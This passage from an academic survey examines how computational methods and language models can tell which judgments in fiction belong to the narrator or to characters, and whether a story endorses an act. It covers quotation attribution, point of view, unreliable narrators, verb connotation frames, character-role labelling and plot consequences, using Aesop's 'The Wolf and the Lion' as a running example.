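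Quotation marks can also enclose the narrator's words. Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence* opens at the opera in New York, where it was "not the thing" to arrive early. The narrator, not a character, is using this phrase, borrowing it from fashionable society with some irony. A program that deletes everything in quotation marks would delete a clue to what she thinks of these people.

Carroll and colleagues separate characters' speech from their directly reported thoughts and from embedded texts such as letters and newspaper advertisements. This helps in studying endorsement because a letter that denounces the hero gives its writer's opinion, even if it fills a whole chapter. They also built a test set of 12 deliberately difficult samples, because existing public test sets consist overwhelmingly of well-known nineteenth-century novels, and a program that does well on those may do much worse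 on other fiction.

The next step is to match each quotation to a character. *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst, 2022) provides the standard test, which contains 35,978 quotations from 22 novels. Two literature students annotated each novel independently and then settled their disagreements.

The narrator of *Pride and Prejudice* attributes the novel's first quotation to "his lady", meaning Mr. Bennet's wife. To identify the speaker, a program has to link the quotation to that phrase and then to Mrs. Bennet, whom the novel does not name until the second chapter. The two leading systems that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested correctly attributed only 62% and 63% of the quotations in the corpus.

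Later systems used new kinds of information. In *Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) gave a program a summary of how each character talks, based on quotations whose speaker the text names. This helped the program identify who spoke the other quotations.

By August 2026, accuracy in identifying who speaks each quotation had reached 94.5%, according to Michel, Attali and Epure's *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026). Their system reads a long stretch of text and identifies the speakers of all the quotations in it together, while most earlier systems handled one quotation at a time. They tested it on novels it had not seen in training.

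| What the narrator provides | Example from *Pride and Prejudice* | Share of quotations | Accuracy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's name | "replied Elizabeth" | 33% | 99.3% |
| A pronoun or description | "he soon afterwards added" | 29% | 95.5% |
| Nothing | "But not before they went to Brighton?" | 37% | 89.3% |

Expected accuracy therefore depends on the book. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 84% of the quotations come with the speaker's name, compared with 12% in an English translation of Dostoevsky's *The Gambler*. The novels in the corpus average about 1,600 quotations each, so an error rate of 5.5% would assign roughly 90 quotations per novel to the wrong speaker.

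The test is also easier than real use in two ways. The system receives a correct list of the novel's characters, and the scores cover only characters the novel mentions at least ten times. They would exclude a servant who appears once and tells the hero what everyone thinks of him, although her remark might matter more to a study of endorsement than most of what the hero says.

Even perfect attribution would identify only the speaker. Characters lie, flatter and joke, so a program that correctly attributes a compliment may still be wrong about what the speaker thinks.

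### Finding thoughts that look like narration

Novelists often present a character's thoughts without quotation marks or a phrase such as "she thought". In a scene from Zibby Oneal's novel *War Work*, Zoe asks Joe Bunch what he is doing, and he says he is spying. She is furious. The narration then reads, "Joe Bunch was awful." This is Zoe's opinion, though it is worded as if it were the narrator's. A program that removed only the dialogue would record that the narrator condemns him.

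Wiebe's *Tracking Point of View in Narrative* (1994) describes an algorithm for detecting such sentences. She calls a sentence *subjective* if it presents a character's thoughts, perceptions or feelings, and *objective* if it simply narrates events or describes the fictional world. She searched more than forty novels and short stories for regularities in how writers begin, continue and resume a character's point of view, and turned these into rules.

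The algorithm goes through the text in order. For each sentence it first decides between subjective and objective, using clues such as evaluative words, verb tense and whether the sentence before was subjective. If the sentence is subjective, the algorithm then has to find the character:

1. If the sentence identifies the person, as in "Dennys thought" or "Zoe was angry at Joe", it chooses that person.
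2. If not, it considers the character whose point of view the text took most recently and, in some positions, a character who has just done something.
3. If a new scene has begun since the text last took a character's point of view, it no longer assumes that this point of view continues.

Another scene from the same novel illustrates the rules. Zoe would like to punch Rosie, and can't understand why her parents don't see that Rosie is a phony. An argument follows, and their father stands up and sends Zoe to the kitchen with her plate. The next sentence is "There was no use arguing." It expresses a judgment but doesn't mention anyone who might hold it. The last point of view in the text was Zoe's, and the scene hasn't changed, so the judgment is hers, even though eight objective sentences separate it from her earlier thoughts.

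A reader who misjudges whose view a sentence expresses can get the facts of a story wrong as well as its values. Wiebe quotes the sentence "This was David's boy" from another novel. The child is a girl named Casey, and the character who sees her mistakenly believes she is a boy. Objective sentences are true in the fictional world, but subjective ones may be false, and this also applies to "Joe Bunch was awful."

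On unrestricted text, a person had to give the algorithm the relevant features of each sentence, such as whether the sentence described an action or a state of mind. This made the algorithm far from practical to run on a whole library.

Wiebe also left out parables, folktales, stories whose narrators voice their own attitudes, and irony that does not come from a character. These limits exclude "The Wolf and the Lion". They made the problem manageable, because a sentence could then be only a fact or a character's view. But they also rule out the most useful possibility for a study of endorsement, which is that the narrator is giving an opinion.

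### Identifying whose perspective a passage takes

More recent work uses language models to label whole passages for *focalization*, the choice of whose perceptions and thoughts the narration follows. *Says Who?* (Hicke, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 256 paragraphs from 16 novels by Stephen King, who often switches between perspectives. Three people labeled each paragraph, and they settled disagreements through discussion or with an outside judge. Nine models worked from the same written definitions as the annotators, while eight simpler ones, including two that only count words, learned from 300 other labeled paragraphs.

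GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did best. The scores below are *F1* scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect score is 100.

| Focalization | What the narration gives | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | What one character knows, thinks and feels | 88.7 |
| External | What an outside observer could see | 84.8 |
| Zero | The thoughts and actions of any character, from an all-knowing narrator | 36.2 |
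| All passages | | 84.8 |

The overall score hides the failure on all-knowing narrators because it weights each type by how common it is. The different models' scores imply that only about 14 of the 256 paragraphs had such a narrator, while about 173 were internal. A program that always answered "internal" would therefore be right about 68% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. The low score for all-knowing narrators rests on few examples, but it is worrying because a narrator who knows everyone's mind is well placed to judge them all.

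People found the task hard too. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.55 for the first 96 paragraphs and 0.65 for the rest. One difficult paragraph, from *Wizard and Glass*, describes a boy's "incredible slyness" in carrying on an affair. The words are part of the narration, but the thoughts clearly belong to a character named Jonas, who is revising his low opinion of the boy and his friends. The annotators agreed to label such paragraphs internal. Without that label, a program might attribute Jonas's opinion to the narrator.

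Piper and Bagga (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, found a similar gap between GPT-4's ability to detect speech and its ability to judge perspective. It scored a perfect F1 of 1.0 at detecting whether a passage contained dialogue, but 0.64 at judging how far a passage lets readers see through the characters' eyes. They used only ten passages for each question, and all three annotators agreed on only four of the ten perspective passages. GPT-4's answer always matched at least one annotator's, so the low score may be partly due to the question itself. Newer models may well do better, but the improvement will be hard to measure while people disagree this often.

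A focalization label also isn't enough to show whose judgments a passage contains. The "internal" label that Hicke and colleagues use covers a paragraph of at least 50 words and does not identify the character it follows. Even when a narrator follows a character, he can still judge him. In "He admired his ridiculous hat in the mirror," the admiration is the man's, but "ridiculous" is almost certainly the narrator's word. A single label for the sentence would attribute both to the man. To find out what the narrator thinks, we would have to assign each evaluative word separately to the narrator or a character.

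### Using a word and mentioning it

Even outside the characters' speech and thought, narration can contain other people's judgments, as Wharton's "not the thing" does. Philosophers distinguish *using* a word from *mentioning* it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Quoting someone is also a form of mention, so a writer who quotes an insult has not insulted anyone.

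Programs that moderate online discussion have to deal with this difference constantly. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied *counterspeech*, replies that challenge hateful or false posts. For instance, a reply saying that it is inaccurate to call a Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy has to repeat the false claim to reject it. The researchers asked models which of the original posts and replies were hateful or misinformation, and counted it as a mistake whenever a model flagged a reply.

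They then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction with a longer prompt, without retraining it. In the prompt, they defined use and mention, explained that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, and gave examples. They also instructed the model to reason step by step and, before answering, to decide whether the language was used or mentioned.

| Task | Prompt | Replies wrongly flagged | Harmful posts correctly flagged |
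|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Ordinary | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Hate speech | With the distinction | 1.6% | 77.6% |
| Misinformation | Ordinary | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Misinformation | With the distinction | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The longer prompt removed most of the mistakes but slightly increased the number of harmful posts missed. Using only the examples or only the explanation produced just part of this improvement.

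A separate test suggests that many of the errors came from confusing mention with use. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether a reply used or mentioned the problematic language, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It then wrongly flagged about 16% of the replies it had misread, but only 5% of the others.

Quotation marks, which should make a mention obvious, did not help. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the replies to hate speech that contained quotation marks and 7% of those that did not. These percentages appear to represent 2 of 7 replies and 6 of 83, so they are weak evidence on their own, but the pattern was similar for misinformation. The researchers suspect that people use quotation marks when repeating especially harsh language, and the models react to that language.

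The models also made fewer mistakes when a reply to misinformation rejected it bluntly, with words such as "fake" or "lying". Fictional narrators are rarely this blunt. A novelist can show contempt for a phrase by repeating it a little too often, and programs will probably miss this more often than they miss a polite correction on social media.

The researchers in this experiment chose only replies that reject what they mention. In fiction, a narrator who repeats a character's word may reject it, agree with it or have no view. When we recognize a mention, we know not to count the word as the narrator's own judgment, but we still have to find out what the narrator thinks of it.

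Moral vocabulary can mislead models in the same way, as *The Moralization Corpus* shows. The paper defines moralizing as invoking a moral value to support a demand, for example that we should stop eating meat because it makes animals suffer. A sentence about researchers collecting data on child poverty contains a moral phrase but no demand. The paper used a dictionary of about 3,000 morally charged words to collect 11,503 German passages, and only 21% of them moralized.

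Five language models, each with seven different prompts, produced 729 false alarms on the 150 test texts. Some came from borderline texts or missing context, and others from models reacting to words such as "duty", "right" or "wrong" in quotations and neutral descriptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small, the weakest of the five, had the most trouble recognizing neutral texts.

Some of these false alarms correctly detect a judgment, however. One passage says that politicians caused the world wars with "breathtaking recklessness". This plainly condemns the politicians, but the researchers count the passage as neutral because it makes no demand, which their definition of moralizing requires. Anyone who wants to train a program to find endorsement would need to relabel such passages.

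### Deciding whether to believe the narrator

Once we know which judgments are the narrator's, we have to ask whether the work shares them. A novel with an untrustworthy narrator sometimes does not. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) introduced TUNA (Texts with Unreliable Narrators), the first dataset for training programs to recognize such narrators.

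The dataset contains 817 short first-person texts: 499 excerpts from fiction, 106 blog posts, 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 100 hotel reviews. Ten annotators who had studied English literature checked the texts for three kinds of unreliability. At least two annotators read each text, then discussed any disagreements and chose a final label.

*Intra-narrational* unreliability shows in how the narrator talks. The annotators needed to find only one "verbal tic", such as hedging, digressions, a defensive tone or admitted gaps in memory. *Inter-narrational* unreliability comes from a second perspective, either because another character contradicts the narrator or because the narrator describes an unreliable younger self and shows no sign of having changed. For *inter-textual* unreliability, the narrator has to resemble a stock figure from literature: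 a naïf who doesn't understand what is going on, an overwrought madman, a scheming rogue (the *pícaro*) or a clown who turns every story around.

Brei and colleagues tested six language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 medium, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. They tested each with no examples and with a few, and also trained the four open models on the fiction. The scores are *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so rare answers matter as much as common ones. The last column, which can be calculated from the published label counts, shows what a program would score if it found verbal tics in every text and no contradictions or stock figures in any.

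| Kind of unreliability | Annotators' kappa | Best macro F1 | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-narrational (verbal tics) | 0.75 | 63.9 | 41 |
| Inter-narrational (second perspective) | 0.71 | 35.8 | 26 |
| Inter-textual (stock figures) | 0.73 | 30.8 | 11 |

The annotators agreed well, so vague labels alone don't explain the models' low scores. The models learned something, but even these results overstate their ability a little, because each is the best of 26 combinations of model and method. The best scores for verbal tics and stock figures came from Llama 3.3 70B, given one example of each answer. On verbal tics, o3-mini, the only model designed to reason before answering, scored between 42 and 44, hardly better than always answering that tics are present. Most of the six models were small even at the time, and stronger ones may do better.

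The models often read too much into the text. They found hedging and defensiveness in phrases that the annotators thought harmless, though they also overlooked digressions. They reported that another character contradicted the narrator when they had only predicted that one would. They also tended to label narrators mad for describing their emotions.

A better score would still not show what a story endorses. Booth called a narrator unreliable if the narrator departs from the values of the work. The TUNA labels record hedging, contradiction and resemblance to stock figures, and a narrator can show any of these while sharing the work's values completely. In one hotel review, a guest complains about weak coffee and a hard mattress at a hotel that a friend had recommended. The annotators labeled the guest as contradicted by another character because the friend evidently liked the place. Their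 disagreement may be a reason to read other reviews, but the guest has not departed from any values in the text.

Verbal tics such as hedging are just as weak a guide. The annotators found them in 97 of the 112 Reddit posts, as expected in a forum where people ask whether they were wrong. Someone who says "I may be misremembering" is often more trustworthy than someone who never does. A murderer who proudly narrates his crimes without hedging could pass as reliable by this measure.

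The most instructive example in the dataset comes from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has just misled men looking for runaways to protect Jim, who is escaping from slavery. He feels "bad and low" because he is sure he has done wrong. Most readers think the novel approves of what he did and condemns the society that taught him to be ashamed of it. The annotators labeled Huck a naïf and noted that he does not understand the complexity of his surroundings.

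That description is fair, but a program can't use it to decide how to treat Huck's judgment. Huck is reliable about events and mistaken about their morality, so a single label for him as narrator is not enough. If the program accepts his moral judgment, it will conclude that the novel condemns helping Jim, but if it discards everything an unreliable narrator says, it will lose his account of what happened, which readers have no reason to doubt.

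A dataset for studying endorsement would need a separate label for each of the narrator's judgments, showing whether the work endorses it. The annotators would also need to read much more of each book than TUNA includes. Its longest text has about a thousand words, and its excerpts from fiction are usually much shorter. Someone who had read only Huck's paragraph might recognize his confusion, but would have little evidence of the novel's overall stance on slavery.

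### Who judges whom in the fable

The speakers in "The Wolf and the Lion" are easy to identify because the fable has only two speeches and names the speaker of each. We can then sort the evaluative words as follows.

| Word | Whose word it is | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| "stolen" | The narrator's | The wolf's taking of the lamb |
| "unrighteously" | The wolf's | The lion's taking of the lamb |
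| "righteously" | The wolf's idea, which the lion repeats | The wolf's claim to the lamb |
| "jeeringly" | The narrator's | The tone of the lion's reply |

"Righteously" is the word most likely to mislead a program. The lion says that the lamb was righteously the wolf's, and a program that took him literally would record that he accepts the wolf's claim. But he is mockingly repeating the wolf's own language, so this is a mention, though the word has no quotation marks of its own to show it. Only the "eh?" and the question about a gift from a friend show that he means the opposite.

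That leaves "unrighteously" as the only explicit condemnation in the fable, and the wolf who says it is a thief. The word is poor evidence that the fable condemns the lion, since the wolf would say it either way. But the wolf's own stealing doesn't show that the lion was right, because a hypocrite's complaint can be true.

We have no reason to distrust the narrator, but the narrator gives no opinion on the lion's robbery. If the wolf told the story, "unrighteously" would become the narrator's word without any change to the plot. People would probably still see through him, but a language model might not, because retelling a story in another voice can change the model's verdict.

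## Measuring sentiment toward characters

Narrators can take sides through their choice of words, even without stating an opinion of a character. "The soldiers guarded the village" and "The soldiers occupied the village" could describe the same soldiers, but readers may feel differently about them. Researchers have developed several ways to turn such cues into a score or a label for each character. If stories mostly approve of what their sympathetic characters do, these scores would also be evidence of whether a story endorses a particular act.

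The sentiment of a whole passage is the easiest thing to measure, but it doesn't show how the writer regards each character. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, examined how the *New York Times* described LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. One of their measures averaged the pleasantness of the words in each paragraph, using a dictionary that rates 20,000 words from 0 to 1, with "nightmare" near the bottom and "love" near the top. They point out that a sentence such as "A violently attacked B" would probably score very low, even if the writer has nothing against B. By this measure, a chapter in which a mob beats the heroine would give her and the mob the same low score.

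### Attitudes built into verbs

To give A and B separate scores, Mendelsohn and colleagues used a dictionary of verbs that Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) had compiled for *Connotation Frames*. A *connotation frame* is the entry for one verb. It records the attitudes that the verb implies toward the one who acts, called the *agent* (a), and the one acted upon, called the *theme* (t). With w for the writer, the frame for "x violates y" includes these entries:

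| Notation | What it records | "x violates y" |
|---|---|---|
| P(w → a) | The writer's attitude toward the agent | Negative |
| P(w → t) | The writer's attitude toward the theme | Positive |
| P(a → t) | The attitude between agent and theme | Negative |
| E(t) | Whether the event is good or bad for the theme | Bad |
| V(t) | Whether the writer takes the theme to be valuable | Valuable |
| S(t) | The theme's likely state of mind afterwards | Unhappy |

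Effect, value and state of mind have entries for the agent too, so a full frame has nine.

Rashkin and colleagues took 1,000 verbs common in the *New York Times* and put each one into five three-word sentences. Three crowd workers answered questions about each sentence. The average of their fifteen answers gives a score from −1 to 1, and scores between −0.25 and 0.25 count as neutral.

For "attack", P(w → a) is −0.6 and P(w → t) is 0.23. To score a character, a program finds the sentences in which she is the subject or object of a listed verb, then averages the writer's implied attitude toward her. Suppose a novel contains four such sentences about a farmer named Mara:

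- "Bandits attacked Mara": 0.23
- "Soldiers attacked Mara": 0.23
- "A bear attacked Mara": 0.23
- "Mara attacked the bear": −0.6

Her average is (0.23 + 0.23 + 0.23 − 0.6) / 4 = 0.02, almost exactly neutral. Most readers would side firmly with her, but the score for the one blow she strikes nearly cancels the scores for the three attacks she suffers, and the method can't record that she was defending herself. Even without that blow she would average 0.23, which Mendelsohn and colleagues call weakly positive but which is neutral by the cutoffs in *Connotation Frames*.

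About 47% of the verbs imply a positive attitude toward the agent and only 8% a negative one, so a character who does a lot is likely to score above zero whatever the author thinks of her. Comparing characters within a book makes more sense than asking whether one character's score is positive.

The scores are rough. The crowd workers rarely gave opposite answers, but they often disagreed about whether a verb implied any attitude at all, and their average agreement was only 0.25 by Krippendorff's alpha. Rashkin and colleagues also trained a model to fill in the frames of new verbs. In one test, the model correctly predicted the writer's attitude toward the agent for 62% of verbs, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. By design, the frames don't account for context, so doctors who attack an infection get the same score of −0.6 as bandits who attack.

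Fiction also makes it harder to tell whose words a sentence contains, since the "writer" in a frame could be the narrator or a character. Neugarten (2025), in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*, tested a program that applies verb dictionaries to stories by measuring characters' power and agency in 745 pieces of fan fiction about the Greek god Hades and the goddess Persephone. Scoring the writer's attitude would require the same steps. The program has to parse each sentence, work out who "she" is and look up the verb, and an error at any step carries over to the next.

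The program counted Persephone and Kore, two names for the same goddess, as separate characters. Neugarten left out stories of more than 10,000 words because programs identify characters less reliably in longer texts. That limit would rule out nearly every novel. She also found that the program missed much of the power that the stories conveyed through metaphor. The program's great advantage is that anyone can see exactly which verbs produced a score.

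### Acts that help or harm

A connotation frame gives an attacker −0.6 whether the target is a child or a dragon. Twenty years after Wiebe's work on point of view, Wiebe and Deng (2014), in *An Account of Opinion Implicatures*, set out rules that take the target into account. An *opinion implicature* is an attitude that a sentence implies without stating it. The rules deal with *good-for* events, which help someone or something, and *bad-for* events, which do harm. In simplified form, they connect the writer's attitude toward an act with the writer's attitude toward those involved:

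| Connection | If the act helps its target | If the act harms its target |
|---|---|---|
| Between the act and whoever does it | Same attitude | Same attitude |
| Between the act and its target | Same attitude | Opposite attitude |

Each connection works in both directions. "The bill would curb skyrocketing health care costs" contains one explicit opinion, and the rules lead from it to the writer's view of the bill:

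1. "Skyrocketing" shows that the writer dislikes the costs.
2. Curbing the costs reduces them, so it is bad for them. Since the writer dislikes the costs, the writer approves of curbing them.
3. The bill does the curbing, so the writer approves of the bill.

The same reasoning applies to a knight who attacks a dragon. If the narrator dislikes the dragon, the narrator approves of the attack and therefore of the knight. Under the connotation frame, however, the attack would count against him.

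Wiebe and Deng built a system to explore these inferences, not to analyze novels. People have to mark the explicit opinions and events by hand, and the system processes each sentence separately. Wiebe and Deng do cite a study by Reschke and Anand, which found that inferences from an act to its target were generally correct in real sentences.

The riskiest inference for our purposes is that a writer who likes someone also approves of what that person does, even when it harms somebody. The system applies this rule only by default and drops it when there is evidence to the contrary, but in a novel that evidence may come 200 pages later.

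The system also can't attribute to a writer both a positive and a negative attitude toward the same target. Wiebe and Deng suggest splitting the target into a good aspect and a bad one if necessary. Fictional characters will usually need this, and the obvious way to split a character is into separate acts.

### Naming the hero, villain and victim

A program can label characters as heroes, villains and victims instead of calculating a score. An earlier program did this by finding the names in a news article, measuring the sentiment of the words around each one and checking those words against a dictionary. Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash (2022), in *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*, instead asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Their prompt consisted of the question "Who is the villain in the following text?", the text and the word "Villain:". The model then completed the prompt.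 They asked about heroes and victims in the same way.

They compared the two methods on local newspaper articles about fracking, in which other researchers had already labeled the roles. An answer counted as correct if it belonged to the right group. The four groups were the public, the government, environmental organizations, and the oil and gas industry.

| Role | Labels | GPT-3 | Dictionary method |
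|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 20 | 50% | 15% |
| Victim | 20 | 90% | 65% |
| Villain | 17 | 47% | 18% |
| All | 57 | 63% | 33% |

GPT-3 was clearly better, but it still misidentified about half of the heroes and villains. Both methods did best on victims, perhaps because the victim in these articles was usually the public.

The test also left out any article that lacked the role in question. GPT-3 named a hero, a villain and a victim every time, whether or not the text had them. In paragraphs from presidential speeches, a smaller version of the model often gave one party all three roles. For Republican presidents' speeches, it named al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, as a victim. Stammbach and colleagues suggest letting the model answer "not applicable", for the same reason that human annotators need a "left open" option.

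GPT-3 did much better on plot summaries of eleven famous Disney films. Stammbach and colleagues found all 33 of its answers defensible. But the model may have learned from its training data, rather than from the summary, that Cruella de Vil is the villain of *101 Dalmatians*.

Otmakhova and Frermann (2025) ran a harder test in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*. They gave six models 100 American news articles on climate change and asked which of ten groups, such as the government or environmental activists, filled each role, such as hero or villain. Annotators had labeled the roles from each article's own perspective, so in an article that promotes climate skeptics, the skeptics are the heroes and environmental activists are the villains.

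| Role | Human agreement (alpha) | Best model's macro F1 | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Villain | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Victim | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

The best results came from OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Mixtral and Llama, the weakest of the six models, too often labeled environmental activists as heroes and pollution as the villain, although neither had that role in many of the articles. In effect, they reproduced the usual view of climate change instead of the article's view. The same error would invalidate a study of endorsement, because a model that treats smugglers as villains by default will miss that a novel presents one as admirable.

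By October 2026, models had become much better at identifying which side a text takes, at least for political memes. *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on whether a meme presents each group from the author's viewpoint or as the target. Google's Gemini 3.6 did best, with a macro F1 of 93, compared with 65 for random guessing.

Gemini scored only 64 at identifying roles, which included fools, losers and monsters as well as heroes, villains and victims. Random guessing would score 21, and on a subset of the memes Gemini outperformed five untrained participants. But it tended to call any negatively portrayed group a villain. This is a serious error when judging what a story endorses, because a story can present a fool's mistake as funny without condemning it.

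One label for a whole text also hides changes in how it treats someone. In *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025), annotators therefore labeled people and organizations at each mention, using 22 roles such as martyr, peacemaker, deceiver and scapegoat. The same politician can be a peacemaker in one paragraph and a deceiver in another. Agreement between annotators was moderate (alpha = 0.56).

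Hobson, Ruths and Piper (2025), in *Evaluating Taxonomy Free Character Role Labeling (TF-CRL) in News Stories*, let language models write their own labels instead of choosing from a fixed list. One example is "Scapegoated Visionary", for an invented article arguing that Mark Zuckerberg gets too much blame. The label shows that other people condemn him and that the article disagrees, which "victim" alone would not. Crowd workers judged 97% of GPT-4o's labels faithful to the text, compared with 81% of those written by trained student assistants. However, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, concludes that labels from language models are not yet always a reliable substitute for expert annotation of narratives.

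### Portrayals implied by actions

Good writers often show what a character is like through behavior rather than adjectives. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether programs can recognize such portrayals. They had language models write 2,000 short stories in which each character had a high, neutral or low level of intellect, attractiveness and power. The stories had to convey these levels through actions, without words such as "clever" or "weak". In one example, Sarah shows high intellect by muttering algorithms and breaking through a firewall within minutes.

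Jaipersaud and colleagues then tested how well another language model, Google's Gemini, could recover the levels. It did best when given the whole story and asked directly. It did worse when it first had to list words describing the character, and worse still when it made the list one sentence at a time. An older program that could handle only simple sentences did worst. Context evidently matters, which is another reason to doubt scores based on single verbs.

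Jaipersaud and colleagues did not test moral portrayal, but they think their method could extend to it. One of their rules would then need to change. The rule counts a character who starts with low intellect and ends with high intellect as highly intelligent overall. A moral version would label a reformed thief good, and anyone who relied on that label would conclude that the story approves of his thefts.

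Keeping each action separate avoids this problem. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) introduced a program that goes through a book or script in short sections, lists what each character does, says and thinks, and attaches a trait to each item. Rosenbusch checked 100 of its results for *The Simpsons Movie* and judged 95 completely correct, but this doesn't count actions that the program missed. It may have missed many, since it produced 1,981 items for *Pride and Prejudice* when it read the novel in short sections but only 578 when it read a chapter at a time.

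Rosenbusch also warns that some actions are easy to misread. For example, a big brother who loses a chess game on purpose may seem bad at chess when he is being kind.

For Homer Simpson, the program listed 94 items, including seven that were impulsive, five self-centered and one self-sacrificing. This list is much more useful for studying endorsement than a single score for Homer. But Bart's most common traits are "rebellious" and "mischievous", and neither word shows whether the film presents his pranks as wrong or as fun.

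### From liking a character to approving an act

Even if we could measure sentiment toward a character perfectly, we would still need to know how well it indicates whether the story endorses the character's acts. A survey of American students gives some indirect evidence.

In *Perceptions of Moral Violations and Personality Traits Among Heroes and Villains*, Eden, Oliver and colleagues (2015) asked 291 students to name one film or television character who was a strong example of a hero and another who was a strong example of a villain. The students then rated their agreement with statements about violations of five kinds of moral norm, such as "This character acts unfairly", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

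| Norm | Heroes' violations | Villains' violations |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.06 | 6.22 |
| Fairness | 1.97 | 5.99 |
| Authority | 2.87 | 5.98 |
| Loyalty | 1.70 | 5.76 |
| Purity | 2.69 | 5.51 |

The average ratings only partly support Eden and colleagues' summary, which says that heroes violate norms of authority and purity, while villains violate those of care and loyalty. Students rated heroes higher for breaking norms of authority and purity than for breaking other norms, but these scores were below 3, which means that students mostly disagreed that heroes broke even these norms. Students rated villains as breaking every kind of norm, with care first and loyalty only fourth.

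The students' choices also limit what we can conclude. Sixty picked Batman as their hero and 105 picked the Joker as their villain, so the results partly describe one franchise. People asked to name a strong example of a hero will probably avoid anti-heroes, whose acts are the hardest to judge from their standing in the story.

However, the ratings suggest that audiences don't treat everything a hero does as proper. They can see that Batman defies the authorities and still regard him as a hero. Students who thought their hero showed less respect for authority tended to find the hero less warm but slightly more competent.

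Eden and colleagues did not ask whether the films approved of any of this. The students could have given the same rating whether a film celebrated Batman for ignoring the police, excused him because the police were corrupt, or treated his behavior as a flaw.

A character score is therefore most useful as a starting assumption. When a novel contains little comment on an act, it is reasonable to guess that the novel approves if the heroine did it and disapproves if the villain did. But the score can't distinguish between two acts by the same character, so a program that relied on it would miss every act of the heroine's that the novel disapproves of. Those acts are the most important ones to find in a study of endorsement, and the heroine's fate may not reveal them, since stories sometimes reward heroes for wrongdoing.

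### The thief as victim

The verb method gives a strange result for "The Wolf and the Lion". We can illustrate the calculation by using the scores for "attack" in place of scores for "steal" and "seize".

| Character | What happens | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Steals the lamb, then loses it to the lion | −0.6 and 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Lion | Seizes the lamb | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The word "seizing" casts the wolf as a victim, which alone moves its score into the neutral range and leaves the lion as the only villain. Yet the wolf's theft is the only act in the fable that the narrator plainly condemns. The object of "seizing" is the lamb, so a program that followed the grammar strictly would not count the wolf as a victim, and the wolf would tie with the lion at −0.6.

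Wiebe and Deng's rules lead to opposite conclusions about the narrator's attitude toward the lion. The narrator condemns the theft by using the word "stolen", so the narrator must dislike the wolf and sympathize with the lamb. The lion's seizure of the lamb is bad for the wolf, which implies that the narrator approves of the seizure and of the lion. But it is also bad for the lamb, which implies that the narrator disapproves of both. The system can't accept both attitudes toward the lion, so it keeps whichever it infers first.

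The solution is to treat robbing a thief and carrying off a lamb as separate parts of what the lion does. A narrator could enjoy seeing the thief robbed and still feel sorry for the lamb.

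## Reading endorsement from rewards and punishments in the plot

The consequences characters face are another clue to whether a story endorses what they did. If a boy cheats on an exam and his school expels him, most readers will conclude that the story disapproves of cheating, even if the narrator never comments. Unlike a sentiment score for the boy, this clue concerns a single act, so it could separate his cheating from the good things he does elsewhere. But in many stories wrongdoers go unpunished, and in some, good people suffer for doing right.

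### From an act to its outcome

The method has four steps:

1. Find the act and the character who does it.
2. Find out what happens to that character afterwards.
3. Decide whether the story presents this as a result of the act.
4. Code the result as a reward, a punishment or neither.

Macbeth murders the king and is rewarded with the crown. Much later, he is killed by Macduff, whose family he has had killed. Someone who stopped reading at the coronation would conclude that the play rewards murder. The third step excludes coincidence. If Macbeth had died of a fever, we could hardly call it a punishment for the murder, unless the play hinted that heaven had sent the fever.

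The fourth step needs definitions of reward and punishment. *Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001) describes those that coders used for the National Television Violence Study, a three-year project of the 1990s. A violent character received a reward if he gained something material, if someone praised him or if he congratulated himself. Punishments included arrest, violence by a third party to stop him, condemnation from another character and his own remorse. The coders looked for rewards and punishments in each violent scene and the scene right after it. They would not have connected Macbeth's death with the murder this way, but they also rated the pattern of punishment across each program.

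These definitions count praise and condemnation from other characters, who may not share the story's values. For a study of endorsement, it is better to record what characters say about an act separately from what happens to the character who did it.

Trained coders can apply such definitions consistently. The median reliability for the different kinds of praise and condemnation was between 0.92 and 1, far higher than Weber and colleagues found when they asked people to name moral foundations. But the coders had spent about 40 hours in class learning the rules, so their agreement doesn't show that theirs is the only possible reading. In *Standardisierte Analysen sozialer Normverletzungen in Fernsehserien*, a German paper on coding norm violations in television series, the researchers call a single permissible interpretation unrealistic and aim only to control how much room coders have to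 interpret.

### Plot units and AESOP

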